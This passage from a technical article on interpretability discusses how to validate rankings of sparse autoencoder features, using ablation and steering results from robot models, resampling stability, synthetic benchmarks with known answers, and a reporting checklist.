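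In π0.5, the same experiment can't distinguish between the rankings. Ablating single features in the vision-language part barely changed the success rate, possibly because other features carry the same information. Ablating 16 random active features together in that part's first layer lowered the success rate by 16 to 90 points, depending on the set of tasks. In the action part, ablating the top features of any activity-based ranking brought the success rate close to zero. A weaker intervention would be needed to see whether one ranking is better than another.

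Even a large effect may have little to do with what the ranking was meant to find. When Jin and colleagues chose features for events in one task and suppressed them in another, success fell by about as much as it had in the original task. The drop was 17.3 points in the new task and 17.8 in the original for OpenVLA, and 26.9 and 24.0 for π0.5. These features seem to matter for movement in general.

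Some of the damage also comes from simply changing the activations. In another test on the action part of π0.5, weakening the chosen SAE feature by 40% lowered success from 99% to 77%. Moving the activation vector equally far along a direction chosen from 64 random ones lowered it to 89%, and moving it that far along a principal component lowered it to 79.5%. So the SAE feature did more damage than the random direction but hardly more than the principal component. When Guo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, attribution still did better than correlation, rank tests and regression slopes.

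A ranking can also miss features that would be useful for steering. Jin and colleagues amplified three ranked and three random features in each of two bowl-lifting tasks. In one task, amplifying a ranked feature made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual. In the other, amplifying a random feature made it lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher. The robot completed the task in every trial at that amplification strength.

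### Stability under new text and other scores

A ranking should produce much the same top features on another sample of similar data. Jin and colleagues tested this by resampling the robot's attempts 1,000 times and ranking the features again. In OpenVLA, the rank correlation with the original list was 0.989, and the new top five typically contained all five original features. In the action part of π0.5, the correlation was 0.951, but the new top three typically contained only two of the original three. The correlation over the whole dictionary can therefore be high even when a third of a short list has changed.

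Stability selection uses resampling to choose the features. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding patterns in nucleotide sequences, splits its data at random into two halves 50 times, runs the whole selection on each of the 100 halves and records how often it selects each feature. It keeps the features whose selection frequency is at least $\tau$, which must be above one half. If each run selects $q$ of $M$ features on average, the expected number of kept features that a run selects no more often than random choice would is at most

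$$\frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,M}$$

With the top 50 of 65,536 features and a $\tau$ of 0.75, the bound is below 0.1. But random choice would select a given feature only 0.08% of the time, so the bound doesn't cover a feature that makes the top 50 in a fifth of all samples, even though few people would call such a feature stable. With only about ten candidates, the bound can exceed the number of candidates, which makes it useless.

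*SeqMaestro* also counts how often groups of related features are selected, treating a group as selected if any of its members is. This is useful after feature splitting, when near-copies may replace each other from one sample to the next, making each look unstable even though the concept is always on the list.

Comparing the top features under different scores shows whether the choice of score matters. In OpenVLA, the window-mean and task-mean rankings shared 95% of their top features, so the two scores are nearly the same and agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The event-aligned ranking shared only 5% with either, but it measures something else, and its top features had much larger effects. Such low overlap would be a failure only between scores that estimate the same quantity, such as attribution and ablation.

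Another check is whether the top features recur across seeds. In the robot study, at most two of the top five features matched between SAEs with different seeds. Ablating each SAE's own top three features in the action part of π0.5 still lowered success by 67 to 89 points. The damage therefore recurs even when the features differ, but this is weak evidence for the ranking because so many active features in that part of the model cause a collapse when ablated.

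### Tests with known answers

None of these checks can show what a ranking has missed. For that, we need data where we know the right answer, such as data we built ourselves. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each and checked how many of the known directions closely matched a learned feature.

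When every direction was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The missing features are therefore mostly rare, and no score can rank them.

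These percentages may not carry over to real models, because the directions in this experiment were active independently of one another. Assumptions like this can change results on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with more realistic artificial features, varied how much each feature's strength fluctuates. Larger fluctuations helped all the SAEs find the right directions but made it harder for them to detect when a feature was active. With the largest fluctuations, the older L1 design was best at finding directions.

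Features with known explanations can also be used to test the score itself. Zhang and Wang gave each of 80 artificial features a correct explanation and a false one that swapped medium and strong activation. Their ordering test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation in steps did so for 67, and methods that check only whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. A ranking based on a fires-or-not test therefore can't be relied on to detect labels that get the strength wrong.

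For a real model, researchers can plant a known answer in the texts, as Jiang and colleagues did with unusual correlations, or in the model. For the flattery ranking, one could add a distinctive phrase to 5, 20 or 60 of the flattering replies and check how high its feature ranks each time. If the feature reaches the top 50 only with 60 replies, a natural feature that occurs in 20 replies could easily be missing from the list.

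One way to test a ranking is to train a model to have a known behaviour, then use the ranking to search for the feature responsible. *Delta-Crosscoder* and the studies of models trained on bad advice use this kind of test. A ranking that fails it is unlikely to do better on harder cases. Passing is weaker evidence, because a behaviour from ordinary training may be spread over many features and harder to trace than one from a short round of narrow training.

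### What a report of a ranking should state

- The model, layer and dictionary, how many features fire on the texts, and which filters removed features before scoring.
- The purpose of the ranking, the formula of the score with any constants, and the texts and output it refers to.
- The number of features tested and the method used to correct for chance.
- For each listed feature, its firing rate per token or per document, the number of texts behind its score, and its score on held-out text with an interval.
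- The result for controls with similar firing rates and strengths, and how many top features had no control.
- The score's distribution on a random network or a random dictionary, including the top of that list.
- The effect of intervening on the top $k$ features and on $k$ active controls, with the strength of the intervention and any general damage to the output.
- How many of the top $k$ remain with resampled text, another seed and another reasonable score.
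- The rarest planted feature that the ranking recovered.
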